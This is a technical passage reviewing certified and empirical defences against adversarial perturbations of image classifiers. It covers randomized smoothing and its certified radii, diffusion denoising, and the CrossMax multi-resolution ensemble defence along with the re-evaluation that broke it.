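The proof works by finding the worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap a great deal, so the votes cannot change much. Among all classifiers that give class A for a share pA of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for A falls to

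Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the vote is tied.

This argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size or design. The radius is also the largest that the two probabilities allow, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer.

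When pB = 1 − pA, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is Ford and colleagues' distance to a flat boundary. Real boundaries are curved, so the base classifier may have errors much closer to the image than R. Smoothing leaves those errors in the base classifier, but a small region of them changes only a few votes.

### Estimating the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They guessed the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then counted how often f chose that class on 100,000 new ones. From this count they calculated a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and they set pB to 1 minus that limit. If the limit was one half or less, the procedure gave no answer. A certificate (a stated radius) therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

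The number of sampled copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the lower limit for pA is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Raising the maximum R to 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

A standard network is not trained on heavily noisy images and may classify noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images. The table gives their results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a radius of at least the given length. The second column shows how much an attacker could change every colour value without exceeding that length.

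| Certified radius | Equal change to every value | σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3/255 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.7/255 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.50 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

Apart from a small chance of sampling error, these are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so a better attack cannot reduce them. More noise allows robustness at larger radii, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers clean accuracy.

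Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Classifying a photograph with 100 copies and no certificate took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. With so few copies, the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could make it decline often by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which keeps the right class ahead but brings the vote close to a tie.

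### Better voters

Making the base classifier more consistent on noisy images increases the certified radius, and an ensemble of separate networks can do this. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) used ensembles of 3 to 10 networks as base classifiers. The average certified radius was 5% to 21% higher than with the best single network in each ensemble, and it reached 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, the best results at the time.

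The gain comes from lower variance. Suppose the right class's lead over the others has a Gaussian distribution across noisy copies. Averaging M networks leaves the mean lead unchanged but reduces the variation, so Φ⁻¹(pA), and with it the radius, grows by the same factor as in the linear calculation for ensembles under attack, √(M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the networks' responses to the same noise. A gain of 21% from ten networks corresponds to a ρ of about 0.65, which on this rough model means that the networks mostly misclassify the same noisy copies. The gain is still proved, unlike those of the ensembles that stronger attacks broke.

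Removing the noise before classifying has helped more. In denoised smoothing, which Salman and co-workers introduced in 2020, a denoiser cleans each noisy copy and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, since such models already learn to remove Gaussian noise. It reported higher certified accuracy than any earlier defence for radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second, local round of smoothing after the denoising, and raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

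These results are the best support so far for the hope that better generalisation brings robustness. The diffusion model learns what natural images look like without training on attacked ones, and voting over the denoised copies then gives a guarantee of robustness. But a standard classifier gains nothing from what the diffusion model has learned without the added noise, the denoising and the vote.

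Denoising also introduces errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that they accumulate when a diffusion model removes noise in many small steps, so the cleaned image can differ substantially from the original. Heavy noise makes this worse because removing it takes more steps. *Beyond Classification* (2025) tests the method on tasks other than classification.

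### From Euclidean to pixel-wise guarantees

Smoothing guarantees robustness within a Euclidean radius, while most published defences use a limit on the change to each pixel value. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the perturbation has length ε√d. A radius of R therefore guarantees robustness to pixel-wise changes of up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, so the radius of 0.64 in the example guarantees robustness only up to about 3/255. A guarantee at the usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74.

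The next table shows how consistent the base classifier would have to be to reach that radius.

| σ | Share of noisy copies that must receive the right answer | Largest radius possible with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | All but about 2 in a trillion | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 99.97% | 1.9 |
| 1.00 | 95.9% | 3.8 |

None of these is easy. At σ = 0.25, sampling cannot establish the radius, and at σ = 1, the noise is as large as the full range from black to white. Ford and colleagues' network, trained on much weaker noise (σ = 0.15), classified only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly.

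Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other perturbation limits. Two papers from 2020 found that for pixel-wise limits there is little to gain. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each input value from any symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². They proved that the pixel-wise radius is at most

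(σ / (2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

For the example on CIFAR-10, this is 5.1/255, only 1.7 times what Gaussian noise achieves. Some alternatives are much worse than Gaussian noise. With uniform noise of the same variance, the guarantee cannot exceed 0.14/255, however consistent the votes are.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the requirement that the noise be independent. They proved that if a noise distribution guarantees pixel-wise robustness for every possible base classifier, its variance in at least 99% of the input values must grow in proportion to d. They conclude that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √d, is almost the best approach available.

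The theorem of Blum and colleagues shows how the required noise grows with dimension more than how much noise a particular dataset needs. For perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a vote of 90% to 10%, noise with a σ of about 0.03 would satisfy the basic bound with its published constant, while Gaussian noise would need a σ of 1.36. The bound of Kumar and colleagues is much tighter but covers fewer kinds of noise.

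Higher resolution does not necessarily make the problem worse either. Cohen and colleagues point out that people and networks can recognise larger images through more noise. If each pixel is replaced by a b × b block of identical pixels, as in Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, the noise that the image can tolerate and the σ needed for a fixed pixel-wise guarantee both grow by a factor of b, so the difficulty is already present in the small image.

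Both theorems also concern guarantees that treat the base classifier as a black box. A method that uses the network's weights may do better. *LipNeXt* (2026) takes this approach with networks of up to billions of parameters, limiting how quickly their outputs can change as the input changes. Its certificates don't rely on sampling, so they cannot be wrong by chance.

### Reducing the cost

Much recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation it needs. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs by the usual method takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It tries to predict the radius for a new image instead of sampling afresh. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) also tries to produce certificates with less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over images.

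*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses a different restriction, the use of one noise level for every image. An image near the decision boundary may need light noise to be classified correctly, while one far from it could still be classified correctly with much more noise, which would give it a larger certified radius.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as before and much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reports 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for an earlier smoothing method, for perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most 3 (an ℓ1 limit). However, it calculates the effect of noise through a linear approximation of the network near the image. Cohen's theorem requires the votes of the real network, and an approximation can miss places where that network's answer changes. Unless a proof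 bounds the approximation's error, the two percentages do not measure the same thing.

### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew inspiration from human vision in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. A standard network learns from still, sharp images, while a person sees a stream of slightly different ones. Small involuntary eye movements shift the image on the retina, and larger ones bring an object into regions of lower resolution and weaker colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that recognising an object in all these versions together makes human vision robust. They speculate that people in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment made more errors when they saw a perturbed photograph only briefly because they got too few versions.

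Their defence imitates this in its input. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, makes versions at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges the smaller ones back to the original size. It shifts each version by up to three pixels in each direction, adds random noise and slightly changes the contrast and colour. It then stacks the four versions into an image with twelve colour channels instead of the usual three, and a single network classifies the stack.

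Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on these stacks. The learning rate (the size of each training step) had to be small. In their tests, networks trained at higher rates could reach good accuracy on clean images without becoming robust.

The second ingredient is a set of predictions from the network's intermediate layers, each made by a simple linear classifier attached to that layer. Attacking the final answer at 8/255 changed only the last few layers' predictions. When an attack made the network answer "car" for an image of a dog, the earlier layers still mostly predicted "dog". Attacks on early or middle layers likewise mainly changed predictions at or near the attacked layer. A defender could therefore combine the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble".

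This experiment does not show that the layers fail independently under every attack, because each attack targeted only one layer. An attacker who knows about the self-ensemble will look for a perturbation that fools many layers at once, as He and colleagues did with the specialists for handwritten digits.

### CrossMax step by step

Plain averaging has a weakness here, because one very confident prediction can outweigh all the others. CrossMax, the combining rule of Fort and Lakshminarayanan, borrows an idea from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that a single extreme bid matters less. It works on the raw scores, or logits, that each predictor gives to each class:

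1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
2. From each class's resulting scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the third-highest score in a self-ensemble, and choose the class with the highest result.

The table applies this to three invented predictors looking at a photograph of a cat. An attacker has fooled only the third.

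| Predictor | Raw: cat, dog, truck | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −1 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C (fooled) | 2, 12, 0 | −10, 0, −12 | −10, 0, −9 |
| Combined | 3.7, 6.0, 0.7 (average) | – | 0, −1, −1 (median) |

The average of the raw scores gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". CrossMax also ties "truck" with "dog", even though all three predictors rank "truck" last. Step 2 makes the final score depend on how closely the predictors agree about a class as well as how highly they score it, and this matters for attacks.

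In tests with ten separate networks at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 4% with neither or only the first, and 0% with only the second or with the order reversed.

### The reported results

The next table gives the clean and robust accuracy, in per cent, that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

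| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network on stacked resolutions | 89.17 | 41.44 | 65.70 | 25.00 |
| With CrossMax over its layers | 87.14 | 53.12 | 65.71 | 46.29 |
| Three such self-ensembles combined | 90.20 | 71.88 | 67.71 | 48.16 |
| Three, with light adversarial training | 87.00 | 78.13 | 61.17 | 51.28 |
| Previous best defence | – | 73.71 | – | 42.67 |

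The third row would have been remarkable if correct. Reaching about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training would mean that a better way of processing images provides nearly all the robustness that others had needed enormous computation to achieve.

The reported figures were uncertain even before anyone designed a new attack. Those for CIFAR-10 come from 128 test images, so their margin of error is seven or eight percentage points, which is more than the lead over the previous record. For the three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, the headline accuracy is 48.16%, but the paper's table also lists 40.63% and 37.32% under the two individual attacks. The headline figure is probably higher because the attacked images were run through the network again with new random noise, and some that had fooled it once no longer did. The lower figures, which are below the previous record,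 matter more if an attacker can try several times.

### What the re-evaluation found

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They reported that standard adaptive techniques cut its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

Those figures were too low because of a programming error, which Fort found while trying to reproduce the attack and describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's result instead of from the original photograph. The total change therefore reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged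 the mistake within days.

The defence still lost most of its robustness after the error was corrected. The revised paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reports robust accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The error had accounted for 7 points of the originally reported 58-point drop on CIFAR-10 and 13 points of the 47-point drop on CIFAR-100.

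Zhang and his co-authors blame severe gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions. The randomness forces the attacker to average gradients over many passes, as with earlier random defences.

The steps of CrossMax show how a combining rule can also mislead an attacker. Suppose that predictor C in the example has not been fooled yet, and gives raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. After step 1, the three predictors' scores for "dog" are −2, −1 and −4. The final score for "dog" is the median minus the highest, or −2 − (−1) = −1. An attacker can raise it by making "dog" more likely for A, but also by making "dog" *less* likely for B, which is the opposite of what the attacker needs. The gradient points towards both changes. The score for "cat" stays at exactly 0 as long as every predictor ranks "cat" first, so its gradient is zero.

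An attacker can avoid this problem by computing perturbations against the plain average of the same predictors, whose gradient points towards "dog" in all of them. Keller Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, tried this with ten ordinary networks. PGD perturbations computed against CrossMax were weak against both rules, leaving CrossMax with 77.8% accuracy and the plain average with 78.4%. Perturbations computed against the plain average cut those accuracies to 2.2% and 2.4%. In this test, CrossMax made errors harder to find but removed few, if any, of them. The test did not include stacked resolutions or intermediate layers, so it does not show whether those help.

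The full defence still scored 11% and 14%. This may be a real gain, since a standard network would normally score about 0% at 8/255, but a better attack could still lower these figures. The re-evaluation covered only the version that Fort had released as a demonstration. The larger and adversarially trained versions behind the best results were not available, so nobody outside has tested them. Fort himself attacked a larger version, using all 54 layers of the network and staying within the perturbation limit, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The original paper had reported 46% for a self-ensemble of that network. If the new figure is close to 20%, Fort's attack removed more than half of the claimed robustness.

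Fort adds that some successful attacks changed what people saw. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, thought a perturbed photograph of the sea showed a mountain, as the network had. Such images should not count against a defence, but two examples are too few to show how common they are. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of all CIFAR-10 test images invalid after attacking their best network. A similar share here would explain only a small part of the drop from 62% to 11%.

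Later defences that combine several altered versions of an image face the same burden of proof. Ballarin et al. (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use adversarial training, clean up the input and combine the results. They report a large improvement over the previous best results against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a modest loss of clean accuracy, and they tested with attacks designed for randomised defences. That is stronger evidence than an ordinary PGD test, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used AutoAttack's version for randomised defences.

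### Do recognisable perturbations indicate robustness?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's second argument for their defence was that perturbations against it often looked like the target class, whereas those against a standard network usually look like noise. When the limit on perturbation size was large enough, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and a cloud into a snowy mountain. They proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model is robust if the perturbations that fool it typically make sense to people.

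The idea is plausible because Gaziv and colleagues' experiment with people suggests that adversarially trained networks often respond only to changes that people would also respond to. An attacker has to change what the image shows to affect such a network.

The re-evaluation provides a counterexample. The defence's gradients produced recognisable shapes, but other perturbations within 8/255 fooled it on most images. An attacker who follows one gradient finds only the perturbations it leads to, whereas a robust defence must withstand every permitted perturbation.

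Stacking resolutions can also make perturbations recognisable without making a network robust. In the coarsest version of a small photograph, each pixel combines a block of 8 by 8 original pixels. Fine speckle largely cancels out within a block, but a change that raises or lowers the values across a whole block survives. Gradients through this input therefore tend to show broad patches and outlines, which people find easier to interpret.

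Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments show the same effect in undefended models. They attacked standard ImageNet classifiers and CLIP with perturbations built as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, adding random noise and shifts during the search, and the results were recognisable pictures. One attack on CLIP gradually turned a portrait of Isaac Newton into one of Albert Einstein. Since these models have no special robustness, the recognisable shapes must have come largely from the search method.

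Robust networks do not always produce recognisable images either. In Fort's later work with Salvatore and Ganguli on the dimension of confident regions, most samples from even the most robust networks looked like noise to people.
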